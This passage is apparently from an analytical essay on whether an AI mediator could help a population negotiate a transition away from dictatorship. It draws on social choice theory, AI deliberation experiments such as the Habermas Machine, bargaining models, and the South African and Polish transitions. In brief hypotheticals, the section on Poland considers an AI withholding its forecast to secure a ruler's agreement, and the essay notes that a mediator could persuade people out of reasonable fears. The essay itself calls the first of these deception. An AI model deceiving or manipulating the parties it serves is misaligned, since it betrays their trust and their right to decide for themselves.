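- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
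- No single person's preferences always prevail.

With three or more options, no rule meets all these conditions. Counting first choices breaks the second condition. In the example, E comes first with 35% and L last with 32%. If P drops off the list, its supporters move to L, which then beats E by 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about E or L.

Because this is a proof, a more intelligent machine can't avoid the result by learning more about people's rankings. Choosing a rule is partly a choice of values, and sensible rules can disagree. E wins a run-off between the two leading options. E also wins if each first place earns two points and each second place earns one, with 102 points per hundred people to P's 101. P wins if the rule picks the option that the fewest people put last.

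The theorem doesn't show that democracy is impossible, that all rules are equally bad, or that cycles are common. Cycles seem to be fairly rare in real elections. The theorem also covers only rankings. A mediator that knew how strongly people felt could add up the strengths, but it would then have to decide how much one woman's dread of civil war counts against another's longing to vote.

Cycles can't occur under majority rule if the options lie on a single line and everybody prefers options closer to their own favourite. Here the line would run from L through P to E, but the 32% who rank P last don't follow that pattern. Perhaps they would accept the ruler staying if he stopped jailing people, but otherwise want him gone quickly because a long transition would give the army time to pick his successor. If a guaranteed election date removed that fear, they might rank P second. P would then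 beat L by 68 to 32 and E by 65 to 35. So a conversation can sometimes remove a cycle that no method of counting could resolve, although a very persuasive mediator might also talk people out of a reasonable fear.

### The Habermas Machine

AI systems have been helping people find common ground for some years. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, describe how the main ones work. On Polis, which Taiwan used when deciding how to regulate Uber, people post short opinions and vote on each other's. The software groups people who vote alike and looks for opinions that every group supports. Remesh, which the UN uses in peacebuilding, also predicts how people would vote on opinions they haven't seen, and is reportedly right 75 to 80% of the time.

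Ranking opinions by their support across groups can favor one that most people in each group don't support. In an example by Revel and Pénigaud, an opinion supported by 30% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans outranks a more divisive one supported by 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans.

The most thoroughly tested system is the Habermas Machine, which Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who thought that people reasoning together under ideal conditions would reach agreement. It works like this:

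1. About five people each privately write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a batch of statements that might express the group's common ground. A second model predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts.
3. The system combines the predicted rankings using a voting rule called the Schulze method and keeps the winner. It repeats this until it has several winning drafts.
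4. The people rank these drafts themselves, and the same rule picks one.
5. Everyone privately criticises the winning statement. The system then drafts revised versions, the group ranks those, and each person says whether the new winner is better than the old one.

When three majorities form a cycle, the Schulze method in effect ignores the narrowest one. In the example, the narrowest majority is the 65% who prefer L to E, so E wins. A method like this would give the mediator a definite position, but nearly two-thirds of the population would still prefer L to E.

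The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, a group member given some training and promised a bonus for writing statements the group preferred. People chose the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest win over amateurs. Professional mediators might have done better. Neither the machine's statements nor the mediators' went through a round of criticism in this comparison. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at summarising the opinions fairly or including the minority's view.

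The groups also became less divided. The gap between the shares of people on each side of a question grew by about eight percentage points on average. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 23% to 39%. Nothing similar happened when people only read each other's opinions. But opinions also converged in the rounds where the human mediator's statement won, so the cause may be mediation in general rather than anything specific to the machine.

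Tessler and colleagues measured how fairly the statements treated minorities by calculating where each one fell between the "agree" and "disagree" opinions in its group. Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and the first statements gave their opinions the same weight. After the criticisms, that weight rose to 36%. People's own views were still more likely to move towards the majority than away from it.

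For a mediator, the most important result may come from a trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. The share who agreed that Britain should make it easier for asylum seekers to enter rose from 39% before the sessions to 51% afterwards. Views on Brexit didn't change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts, and people may simply have thought harder about the questions. But if a process can turn a minority into a majority in an hour, it does more than measure what people want.

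### Replications and successors

The researchers got similar results in several sets of groups, but no independent team seems to have repeated the experiment with human participants. In a later review, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) say that designers could use the voting rule to give minorities more weight. An earlier version of the system added up predicted strengths of feeling instead of using rankings, and they think that method could reward people for exaggerating.

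Other critics doubt that agreement is the right goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may undermine people's autonomy in working out their own views. Revel and Pénigaud add that the point of Habermas's theory was for people to justify themselves to each other, which participants in the Habermas Machine never have to do. A statement can also win everyone's approval by being so vague that it is little use to a negotiator. A ruler would readily sign a declaration that all citizens deserve dignity, because it requires no specific change.

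Summaries can also underrepresent minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested how well 18 language models summarised Americans' written opinions. When the models summarised 1,000 opinions about tariffs, they represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than others, by up to 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap was about 0.02 on an open-ended question about AI. The differences are small, and the scores came from an automated judge that agreed only moderately with human judges. But the models consistently favoured the majority, and a mediator summarising forty million opinions would repeat that slight unfairness throughout.

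*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) reports a method that focuses on the least satisfied participant. It beat an adapted Habermas Machine on a computed measure of how well a statement serves that person. *Habermolt* (2026) has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf to save them the time that reading and writing take. This would help a population that can't safely meet, but people who never take part have no chance to change their minds or notice that their representative has misunderstood them.

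*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports the most relevant field trial. Between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza, more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders worked with the researchers to produce joint statements, including demands to world leaders. At least 84% of the participants on each side agreed with the statements. That is impressive during a war, but these participants had already chosen to work for peace, so they were easier to bring together than other Israelis and Palestinians would be.

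### When a minority would lose every vote

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object to the Habermas Machine's voting rule. The machine treated minorities well on average, but its rule, the Schulze method, lets a slim majority override everyone else. Suppose a model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The insulting statement wins if a slight majority prefers it and everyone considers the other 99 equally good.

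Chooi and colleagues propose giving each group a veto in proportion to its size, an idea the economist Hervé Moulin developed in the early 1980s. A group containing 30% of the people can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70% of the possible statements to it. For a larger group, that threshold is lower, while a tiny group can block only statements its members consider nearly the worst. The researchers tested the idea on opinions that ChatGPT wrote for invented people, so the test doesn't show how real voters would use such a veto.

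The veto rules out L and P, leaving only E. The 35% who put L last can block it because they prefer the other two options, and two-thirds of the list is just over the 65% threshold for a group of their size. The 67% who prefer E to P can block P because E is a third of the list, just over their threshold of 33%.

Now suppose the mediator lists two slightly different versions of L. The 65% who prefer L to E now prefer half the list to E, which is enough to block it. The 32% who put P last can block P, because they prefer three-quarters of the list to it. Only a version of L survives. The ruler stays because the mediator split one option into two, even though nobody's wishes have changed. The Schulze method is immune to this trick but gives minorities no guaranteed protection. Chooi and colleagues recognise that their veto depends on where the options come from, and say that the source must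 be broadly acceptable to the voters.

In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) ask people to rank the options and to say which ones they could accept. They give three reasons for ruling an option out: too few people accept it, it comes at a disproportionate cost to a minority, or a clearly better option exists. People cannot help block an option they said they could accept. In the version the researchers prefer, a minority's power to block an option also depends on how many people accept it. The method can leave several options, one or none, and somebody else makes the final choice. This suits a negotiation quite well, because a mediator needs to know which outcomes the population could accept as well as which it likes best.

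Proportional vetoes are not enough to protect a small minority in serious danger. A tenth of the population could block only the tenth or so of the options it considered worst, and many of the rest might also be deadly. Alawites make up perhaps a tenth of Syria's population and had formed the core of the Assad government's army. In March 2025, three months after that government fell, about 1,400 people died in massacres on the Syrian coast, most of them Alawites. No vote caused the massacres, but someone in a small minority might understandably fear majority rule more than a ruler she dislikes.

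Some protections should therefore not depend on the count. The mediator could treat physical safety, equal citizenship and perhaps a minority's own language and schools as conditions that every option must satisfy, and give them up only if that minority agrees. The mediator should admit that this is a value judgement. Someone also has to decide which groups get a veto. Bosnia's 1995 constitution gave special powers to Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs and reserved the presidency for them. A Roma politician and a Jewish one, who couldn't stand for president, won a case against Bosnia at the European Court of Human Rights in 2009.

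### Libya and Yemen

The UN has tried simpler tools during real peace talks. On 17 January 2021 Stephanie Williams, who was leading its mission in Libya, held an AI-powered online chat with 1,000 Libyans, most of them in the country (UNSMIL, *ASRSG Williams conducts digital dialogue with 1000 Libyans*, 2021). She asked about politics, security and the economy the day after a committee of Libyan delegates finished a round of talks in Geneva. More than 70% thought the committee's results were positive, 76% wanted national elections that December, and 69% wanted a single interim government first.

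All 1,000 participants supported the ceasefire of October 2020. In a country just out of a civil war, such agreement suggests that opponents stayed away or kept quiet. Participants also needed an internet connection and some confidence that answering was safe. At a UN workshop on digital technology in Libya, one attendee told UNSMIL that digital platforms were too unsafe for an inclusive political process.

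The documented effect on the talks is Williams's promise to use the answers to inform the UN's negotiations. A single interim government took office in March 2021, but the delegates in Geneva had already been working out how to choose one. The December elections never took place, and by late 2025 the UN was still working on rules for holding elections. Its newer Structured Dialogue brought together 124 Libyans chosen from over 1,000 applicants, but their recommendations aren't binding, as Dispatch Risk's *Libya* (2025) notes. UNSMIL says the accompanying online surveys and virtual meetings reached 10,451 people.

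In Yemen, the office of the UN envoy Martin Griffiths held a similar online consultation in June 2020, asking about 500 people about a nationwide ceasefire and how to restart the political process. Most Yemenis had no internet access, so the consultation could not have been representative. Griffiths was then trying to get the government and the Houthi movement to sign a joint declaration, but they never did. There is no clear record that the answers changed either side's position. These consultations probably helped the mediators understand what some people wanted, but they didn't make the population a party to the talks.

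### Should the result bind anyone?

Revel and Pénigaud argue that an AI shouldn't claim to know exactly what a people wants. They think a people's will has no exact content to discover, because the answer depends on the question, the options and the voting rule. A summary of what people think can be more or less reasonable, and it can help them see where they agree and reconsider their own views. But treating it as a command is dangerous, because a ruler or machine that claims to know exactly what the people want can dismiss anyone who objects as opposing the people.

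They give three further reasons. People can check that each ballot counts once, but they can't check how a language model weighed their paragraph against a neighbour's. An AI can't answer for its decisions as an elected official can. And once people believe that a system is wiser than they are, they may stop feeling entitled to disagree with it. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*. They want AI to help citizens inform themselves, express their views and understand each other, but to be kept at a distance from formal decisions.

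The first of these reasons may weaken with time. If people submit their own rankings and the rule for combining them is public, anyone can repeat the count, and a superintelligence might explain its summaries much better than present systems can. But the concern about deference would get worse as the system improved. The argument also wasn't designed for people under a dictatorship. In a democracy, a summary of public opinion goes to a parliament, which then decides. People under a dictatorship have no such body, so if nobody turns the summary into a position, the ruler has nobody to negotiate with.

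A reasonable compromise is for the mediator to take the summary to the ruler as a provisional, nonbinding position, on the understanding that people can correct it during the talks and reject the final settlement in a referendum.

### Options, order and voting rule

Three choices would have to stay with the people, because each can decide the result without changing anybody's wishes:

- **The options.** The mediator can draft some, but any reasonably large group should be able to add its own, including the option of leaving things as they are. Someone other than the mediator should decide when two versions count as one option.
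- **The order.** It is best to have people rank all the options at once. If the talks force them to take one question at a time, they could draw lots for the order, which at least prevents anyone from choosing it to suit themselves.
- **The voting rule.** People should settle it before anyone knows the rankings. Once the mediator has seen them, it can no longer recommend a rule without also recommending a winner.

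Choosing a voting rule requires another voting rule, which leads to a regress. Democracies mostly use rules they inherited, but a people that has never voted freely may not have any. The mediator could ask a few hundred randomly chosen citizens and exiles to pick a rule, if they could meet safely. They would have no mandate either, but they wouldn't know whom their choice would help, and a later free vote could replace the rule.

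The mediator could still explain what each rule tends to favour, count the rankings, and warn people when the rules disagree. In the example, it should tell people that E, P and L each lose to one of the others, and ask which of the three they could accept. If most people could accept either E or P, the mediator would have a range to bargain over when it met the ruler.

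## Reaching a deal with the ruler

Even if most people could accept either early elections or a phased transition, the ruler can refuse both. Telling him the country would be better off free won't help much, because he may well agree and still expect to be worse off himself.

### The people a ruler has to keep happy

Dictators depend on other people to govern. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) distinguish the selectorate, everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, from the winning coalition, the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. A dictator's winning coalition may be a few hundred generals, party bosses and relatives.

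Suppose the ruler has $1 billion a year to spend on supporters. If he needs ten million of them, he can give each one only $100, and he would probably be more popular if he built hospitals instead. If he needs 500, he can give each one $2 million. Those 500 will be loyal because they have so much to lose if he falls, as the Independent Institute explains in a review of *The Logic of Political Survival*, the book-length version of the theory. His successor would also need only a few hundred supporters and might not pick the same ones.

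Political freedom threatens this arrangement because a ruler whom voters can remove needs millions of supporters. On this theory, some members of the coalition might still gain from reform, since leaders with large coalitions govern better and their countries grow richer. For example, a general who wants to open a hotel could benefit, though the head of the secret police probably couldn't.

A ruler who wanted reform might therefore fear his own side. On the economics website Econlib (2013), readers discussed what to advise Kim Jong Un, assuming he cared about North Koreans but didn't want to die in a coup. One suggested paying $100 billion to buy out his inner circle, which the commenter put at under 1,000 people, an average of over $100 million each. Another objected that such a payment would encourage people to become tyrants, since the worst oppressors could charge the most. The figures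 are guesses, but the objection applies to any compensation a mediator might offer.

The makeup of the coalition matters as well as its size. Geddes, Wright and Frantz point out in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* that the theory treats the size as fixed, so it can't explain how one kind of government turns into another. They put more weight on whose interests the inner circle represents and whether its members can restrain the dictator. Twenty generals who command their own troops can tell him to negotiate in a way that twenty friends who owe him their jobs can't.

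A ruler can also gain from limits on his power. Myerson (2019) shows in a mathematical model that a leader who answers to nobody can recruit only limited support, because people expect him to cheat them once he has won. He does better if he organises his supporters into a court that could bring him down. A mediator could use this argument with a ruler who sees every limit on his power as a loss. But the court in the model protects the ruler's supporters, who may be the people who most want the repression to continue.

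### Dividing 100

Suppose everything a country could offer the people in it is worth 100. Today the ruler and his coalition get 70, the rest of the population gets 10, and 20 is lost to repression. The loss includes the cost of informers and prisons, and the useful things people don't do because they are afraid. If the two sides agreed to end the repression, they would have another 20 to share.

A party's fallback is what it gets if negotiations fail. A common rule, which follows from work the mathematician John Nash published in 1950, gives each party its fallback plus half of the gain from a deal. Under this rule, the ruler gets 80 and the population gets 20.

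A mediator that is neutral from today's position rewards the oppressor, and leaves him with more the harsher he has been. In this deal, the population's share doubles, but the ruler receives a bonus of 10 for ceasing to jail people. If he had first cut the population's share to 4 and taken 76 for himself, the same rule would give him 86.

Now suppose the fallbacks are 20 for the ruler and 40 for the population, perhaps because the army would no longer fire on a crowd. Under the same rule and with the same total, the gain is 40, so the ruler gets 40 and the population gets 60.

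A mediator could argue that these are the right fallbacks even if the army is still loyal, since nobody should profit from having oppressed people. That is morally reasonable, but a ruler who can keep 70 will turn down 40. Starting from today's position is also a moral choice, because it treats whatever the ruler has taken by force as his. The mediator has to choose, but it can show the population both calculations and let people decide whether to settle for 20 or hold out for more.

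Holding out makes sense only if something such as a strike, sanctions or a mutiny will make having no deal worse for the ruler. A mediator that helped bring one about could get a much fairer deal, but it would have to avoid turning pressure into coercion.

The arithmetic also requires measuring very different things on one scale, as if people could trade them for one another. A promise not to prosecute a torturer may be worth 5 to him, but it is hard to say what number his victims should assign to it.

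### Promises that somebody could break

Under what economists call the political Coase theorem, parties who can bargain without obstacles should agree on efficient policies, however unequal their power, and so eliminate waste like the 20 lost to repression. Dictatorships can waste a great deal for decades, so there must be obstacles to such bargains in practice.

The obstacle to a deal is often a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit both sides fails because one side could break its promise later. Suppose the ruler gets 70 if he refuses the deal, 80 if he accepts and the opposition keeps its word, and nothing if he accepts and it doesn't. If he thinks the opposition will keep its word with probability *p*, the deal is worth 80*p* to him, so he will accept only if *p* is at least 70/80, or 0.875.

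Paying him more helps less than one might expect. Even if the population let him have the whole gain, so that he got 90, *p* would have to be at least 0.78. A safe place of exile helps slightly more. If he could count on 40 when the promise failed, he would accept the original 80 with *p* as low as 0.75. He would also accept a lower *p* if his present position were less secure. If he thought he had a one-in-four chance of losing everything by staying, then staying would be worth only 52.5, and he would accept the 80 with *p* at about 0.66.

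The population can't be sure that the ruler will keep his promises either. If people who speak out during the talks could end up with nothing when he changes his mind, a promised 20 is worth more to them than the 10 they have only if he is more likely than not to keep his word.

In *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson (1999) use this problem to explain why ruling elites have sometimes given people the vote. In their theory, the poor can threaten a revolution only occasionally, for instance during a war or a depression. The rich could offer them money, but everyone knows the payments may stop once the danger has passed. Extending the vote is more convincing because it changes who sets taxes from then on.

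*Political Economy Lectures 8 and 9* (Acemoglu, 2026) presents a version of the model in which people manage to organise in any given period with probability *q*. If *q* is high, the rich know that the threat will soon return, so they have a reason to keep paying and people can accept payments. If *q* is low, people will probably not get another chance for years, so only a share of power will satisfy them. A mediator working with a population that rarely gets to organise should therefore be wary of prisoner releases and price cuts, which a ruler can easily reverse.

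Democracy creates the opposite commitment problem, since the poor can't convincingly promise to keep taxes low. If the country is very unequal, the rich may prefer a coup. Acemoglu and Robinson give the example of Argentina, where universal male suffrage took effect in 1912 and the army ended democracy in 1930, 1955 and 1976. If inequality is extreme, the rich may repress people from the start. The theory is mainly about money, but a ruler negotiating a deal may worry more about prison than taxes.

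*The Political Coase Theorem* provides some laboratory evidence on commitment. Groups achieved better results when players had more ways to bind themselves, even where only some players could make binding promises and even where they had to redistribute power to benefit from them. The players didn't risk being killed, as a dictator giving up power might, so the experiment supports the logic but can't show how strong a guarantee a dictator would want.

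### What happens to dictators who leave

A ruler who studied his predecessors would have good reason to fear losing office. Geddes and colleagues looked at what happened to dictators immediately after they lost power between 1946 and 2010. Where one man had controlled policy and appointments, with no strong party or army to restrain him, 69% went into exile, were imprisoned or were killed, compared with 37% in dictatorships run by a dominant party.

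Among dictators whose whole regime fell with them, 60% escaped exile, prison and death when a democracy followed, compared with 27% when another dictatorship did. For the leaders of party-based regimes, the figures were 80% and 36%. But even after a transition to democracy, only 36% of the rulers who had governed alone escaped all three. They had left behind no party or professional army that could enforce a promise made to them.

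This helps explain why such rulers seldom negotiate. Force ended more than 80% of their regimes. Nearly three-quarters of the regimes that ended without coercion gave way to democracy, compared with fewer than one in five that ended by force. Geddes and colleagues warn that these comparisons don't control for other differences between the countries, and a government that agrees to hold an honest election may already have been easier to democratise. They suggest that an outsider might get a ruling party or a military government to negotiate by cutting its aid, but would probably have to offer a lone dictator a safe exile as well.

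A ruler can also try to protect himself through the law. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) examined 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 54 of them, the new democracy kept a constitution written under the dictatorship, and 5 of the outgoing dictators (9%) suffered exile, prison or death within a year. In the other 59 transitions, 14 of the dictators (24%) did. Chile is their clearest example. General Pinochet's constitution gave his allies appointed seats in the Senate and a favourable electoral system, and it let the military choose its own chief.

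Albertus and Menaldo think a democracy keeps such a constitution because opponents find it hard to unite around a replacement, and because a government that ignores one clause makes people wonder which others it will ignore. A breach also gives the old elite a clear signal to resist together. But strong dictators may simply be better at both writing constitutions and staying out of prison. Albertus and Menaldo try to correct for this statistically, using the strength of the state and the legislature before the transition, but the correction works only if those had no separate effect on who got punished.

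The data also cover only the first year after a ruler leaves office, and a man who steps down at sixty may be punished much later. They record no punishment for South Korea's Chun Doo-hwan, who left office in 1988, but a court sentenced him to death in 1996. He received a pardon the following year.

### Exile after Pinochet

Dictators used to be able to go into exile more easily. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii, and Idi Amin of Uganda went to Saudi Arabia. In 1998, British police arrested Chile's former dictator, Augusto Pinochet, in London at the request of a Spanish judge, and governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court. *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice* (Krcmaric, 2018) finds that leaders who had presided over mass atrocities used to go into exile about as often as other leaders. Since 1998 they have been about six times less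 likely to do so.

The threat of prosecution also seems to have done some good. In his dissertation, *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric (2015) reports that leaders became about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998, presumably because they wanted to keep exile available. But civil conflicts now last longer if a leader who has already committed atrocities is in power. The estimate for atrocities compares two periods that differed in many other ways, so it is weaker evidence than the finding on exile, which compares two groups of leaders.

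Charles Taylor of Liberia, one of Krcmaric's case studies according to The Foreign Service Journal (2021), accepted asylum in Nigeria in 2003. Three years later Nigeria gave him up, and an international court eventually sentenced him to 50 years in prison. Many people welcomed this, but any ruler whom a mediator now offers asylum can see from Taylor's case that the protection may not last. Bashar al-Assad, whom Krcmaric listed in 2018 among the leaders clinging to power, waited until rebels were entering Damascus in December 2024 before fleeing to Russia, which doesn't accept the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction.

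A mediator can't grant a ruler immunity on its own. A national amnesty doesn't bind the International Criminal Court or judges in other countries, and the UN Security Council can suspend the court's proceedings for only a year at a time. Even if every government agreed, the mediator would be giving away a claim that belongs to the victims. Immunity would also weaken the deterrent for the next ruler, who could expect a similar offer. People may still decide that an amnesty is worth it, but those who lost relatives in the ruler's prisons should have more say in that decision than the mediator.

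### What a perfect mediator could and couldn't do

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that even an ideal mediator will sometimes fail to arrange a worthwhile deal. In their theorem, a buyer and a seller each know privately what an object is worth to them, and neither can be sure that the buyer values it more than the seller. Both have a reason to bluff. If they take part voluntarily, act in their own interest and receive no money from outside, no procedure can guarantee that every worthwhile sale happens.

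If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, a sale is worthwhile half the time. Under the best possible procedure, the sale goes through only when the buyer values the object at least 25 more than the seller does, which happens about 28% of the time. The lost sales are the ones that would have gained the parties less, so they still get about 84% of the possible gain.

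A ruler negotiating his departure resembles the seller, because he alone knows the least he would accept and the opposition alone knows the most it would concede. The comparison is loose, since a settlement has many parts. The theorem also doesn't apply when both sides know that a deal would benefit them, as in the example where everyone can see that repression wastes 20.

A mediator with enough money can get around the limit. It allows the sale if the buyer's reported value is higher than the seller's, then charges the buyer the seller's figure and pays the seller the buyer's figure. Neither party can improve its own price by lying, so both may as well be truthful. The mediator has to cover the difference between the two prices, which equals the entire gain from the sale.

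The political scientist Andrew Kydd argued in 2003 that nobody will believe a mediator that wants only peace. If such a mediator warns the ruler that the opposition will fight unless he concedes elections, he knows it would give the warning even if it were false, because the warning makes peace more likely. He might believe the same warning from an ally who would rather see him win. A mediator known to sympathise with the population would therefore have trouble convincing the ruler that the opposition would fight, though the population might believe it when it said he would make no more concessions.

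Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani reached a more encouraging result in 2015. In their model, each side knows its own strength but not the other's, and a weak side is tempted to pretend to be strong to get better terms. The mediator hears from both sides in private, then recommends a settlement. The mediator is sometimes deliberately vague, so that a side claiming to be strong never learns for certain that its opponent is weak, and a weak side gains less by pretending. Mediation works better than direct talks when the conflict is intense or the uncertainty is great. In the model, a mediator who can only make recommendations prevents as much fighting as an arbitrator who can enforce a decision.

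Kydd's mediator chooses what to say as it goes, while the one in the later model follows a procedure fixed in advance, so the parties know that it isn't distorting the truth to suit the circumstances. A superintelligence could publish its procedure and let experts from both sides inspect it. But the experts would have to be sure that the published program was the one running, which would be difficult if the mediator understood computers far better than they did. Each side could also have its own AI adviser, which it would believe for the same reason people believe their friends.

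A superintelligence could remove several obstacles that human mediators face. It could verify how many soldiers a ruler commands if he let it inspect his forces. It might be rich enough to pay more compensation than any charity could, and it could search millions of possible settlements for one that suited both sides.

A superintelligence couldn't verify a decision that nobody has made yet. An opposition leader may sincerely promise to leave the ruler alone and then lose an election to someone who never made that promise. Albertus and Menaldo stress this danger, because democracy brings in people who had no part in the original bargain. A guarantor, a third party that makes both sides keep an agreement, could help, but a mediator in that role would need the power to enforce the deal, which mediators don't normally have.

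Compensation can also backfire if it arrives too early. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* that rulers threatened by revolution tend to suppress free speech and assembly if their income requires little work from their citizens, as with oil or foreign aid, and are more likely to give way if they rely on taxing people's work. A large payment before a ruler has conceded anything could therefore help him avoid conceding. It would be safer to keep the money out of his reach until he leaves.

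### South Africa, 1990–1996

South Africa's white government and its Black opposition had strong reasons to distrust each other, but they reached a settlement. By the late 1980s neither could win. The government faced sanctions, a stagnant economy and townships it could police but not really govern. The African National Congress (ANC) couldn't defeat the army. It was also losing Soviet support, which made it less frightening to white voters. Nelson Mandela had begun talking to ministers in secret while still in prison.

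President F. W. de Klerk lifted the ban on the ANC and the Communist Party on 2 February 1990 and released Mandela nine days later. In August the ANC suspended its armed struggle. Each side gave up something valuable before they reached a general agreement, but neither was helpless, because the government still had the army and the ANC could still call a strike.

Formal talks began in December 1991. De Klerk's National Party wanted permanent power-sharing, with something close to a veto for the white minority. In March 1992 he asked white voters whether to continue, and 69% said yes, which made it hard for his opponents on the right to claim that he had no mandate. In May the talks stalled over how large a majority should be needed to adopt a new constitution. The next month, attackers killed 45 people in the township of Boipatong. The ANC accused the police of helping the attackers and broke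 off negotiations.

Cyril Ramaphosa of the ANC and the government's Roelf Meyer kept talking. In September, three weeks after soldiers in the Ciskei homeland shot dead 28 ANC marchers, the two sides agreed that an elected assembly would write the constitution. Joe Slovo, a leader of the Communist Party, then proposed a "sunset clause" in return and helped persuade the ANC to offer it. The parties would share power for a limited period, and white officials would keep their jobs or pensions. Slovo reasoned that soldiers and civil servants with nothing to look forward to could wreck a new government, so he offered terms to what coalition theory would call de Klerk's coalition as well as to de Klerk.

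In April 1993 a white extremist murdered Chris Hani, who was probably the most popular ANC leader after Mandela. Mandela went on television to appeal for calm, and within two months the negotiators had set an election date. In November they approved an interim constitution that contained most of the guarantees:

- For five years, any party with at least a fifth of the seats in the National Assembly could appoint a deputy president, and any party with a twentieth could join the cabinet.
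- An elected assembly would write the final constitution, but it had to follow 34 principles agreed beforehand, and a new Constitutional Court would check that it did.
- As Albertus and Menaldo describe, provinces could adopt their own constitutions, minorities could block some local policies, and soldiers, police officers and civil servants were safe from replacement.
- A closing passage promised amnesty for crimes with political aims, and left the details to the next parliament.

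The principles and the court dealt with the commitment problem. The National Party knew it would lose the election, so it needed limits on the winner that the winner couldn't remove alone. The ANC could accept limits that still let a majority govern.

The ANC won 63% of the vote in April 1994, and Mandela became president. The National Party won 20%, barely enough to make de Klerk a deputy president, a post he held for two years. In May 1996 the assembly adopted a final constitution that did not extend compulsory power-sharing, and the National Party announced that it would leave the government. In September the Constitutional Court rejected the text because parts of it broke the agreed principles. The assembly revised it, the court approved the new version, and Mandela signed it in December.

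Parliament had made the amnesty conditional in 1995. People had to apply individually, show that they had acted for a political purpose, and tell the whole truth. More than 7,000 applied to the Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which turned most of them down. The family of Steve Biko, an activist who had died in police custody in 1977, argued in court that the amnesty took away their right to justice. The Constitutional Court ruled against them in July 1996, partly because it doubted that the transition could have happened without an amnesty. Many people who did not get amnesty never faced trial, so the threat of prosecution that was supposed to make them confess proved fairly weak.

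The settlement ended white rule without a full civil war, but about 14,000 people died in political violence while the parties negotiated. Albertus and Menaldo quote a critic who complained that the economy, the courts and the senior civil service stayed largely in the same hands as under apartheid. Mandela had warned voters during the campaign that their lives wouldn't change overnight. People disagree about whether the ANC conceded too much, and the bargaining example suggests this may be because they compare the deal with different alternatives. The ANC did well compared with what the government could have kept by force in 1990, but it got rather little compared with what a fair society would have given Black South Africans.

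Outside mediators contributed very little. Henry Kissinger and Lord Carrington arrived in April 1994 to mediate with the Inkatha Freedom Party, a mainly Zulu party that was boycotting the election, but left within days without starting. A Kenyan academic, Washington Okumu, then helped persuade Inkatha to take part, and the ANC and the National Party promised it international mediation after the election. That mediation never took place. Nobody had the job of enforcing the promise, whereas a court enforced the constitutional principles.

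### Poland, 1989

Poland's Communists negotiated more quickly and miscalculated badly. After strikes in 1988, the government agreed to talk to Solidarity, the trade union it had banned under martial law, with the Catholic Church as a go-between. The Round Table talks lasted from February to April 1989. Solidarity became legal again and could compete for 35% of the seats in the lower house of parliament and all 100 seats in a new Senate. The Communists and their allies kept the other 65% of the lower house for themselves, and everyone expected their leader, General Jaruzelski, to become a fairly powerful president.

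In June, Solidarity won every seat it was allowed to contest in the lower house and 99 in the Senate. Jaruzelski became president by a single vote, but the two small parties that had always supported the Communists changed sides, and by September Poland had a prime minister from Solidarity, Tadeusz Mazowiecki. Communists still ran the army and the police. Jaruzelski left office at the end of 1990. Prosecutors later put him on trial for the shooting of workers in 1970 and for imposing martial law, but he died in 2014 without being convicted.

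The guarantees were weaker than South Africa's because they depended on allies who could leave. But they probably made the first step easier, since a party that expects to keep 65% of the seats doesn't feel it is surrendering.

The Communists might not have agreed if they had known how unpopular they were. After forty years of making criticism risky, they had poor information about how people would vote. An honest superintelligence with accurate surveys could have told them, and the talks might have ended there. Verifying everyone's claims helps when both sides are too pessimistic about a deal, but some good settlements have depended on a ruler being too optimistic. A mediator that withheld its forecast to get his signature would be deceiving him, even though many people would be grateful for the result.

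### When a ruler needs fewer people

In Poland and South Africa, the opposition had power largely because the government needed people to do certain jobs. Polish shipyards and South African mines couldn't run without workers, and neither government could be sure what its soldiers would do if protests spread across the country. If machines could replace these workers and soldiers, strikes would hurt a ruler much less, and he wouldn't have to wonder whether the army would fire on protesters.

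*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) reports that AI already greatly reduces the money and labour needed for surveillance. It compares six AI systems used for policing, surveillance and war, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which flags people for investigation in Xinjiang, and Russia's Sfera, which recognises faces on the Moscow metro. The other four come from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands and Israel, so cheap surveillance isn't available only to established dictators. None of the six replaces an army, and people still have to make the arrests.

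Automating repression could leave the population with much less to gain from a deal and make one much harder to get. Suppose automation cuts the loss from repression in the original example from 20 to 5, and the ruler keeps the savings. Without a deal, he now gets 85 and the population still gets 10, so a deal would add only 5 to share. Splitting that equally would give the ruler 87.5 and the population 12.5. If a broken promise would still leave him with nothing, he would accept only if he thought the promise had at least a 97% chance of holding, up from 87.5% in the original example.

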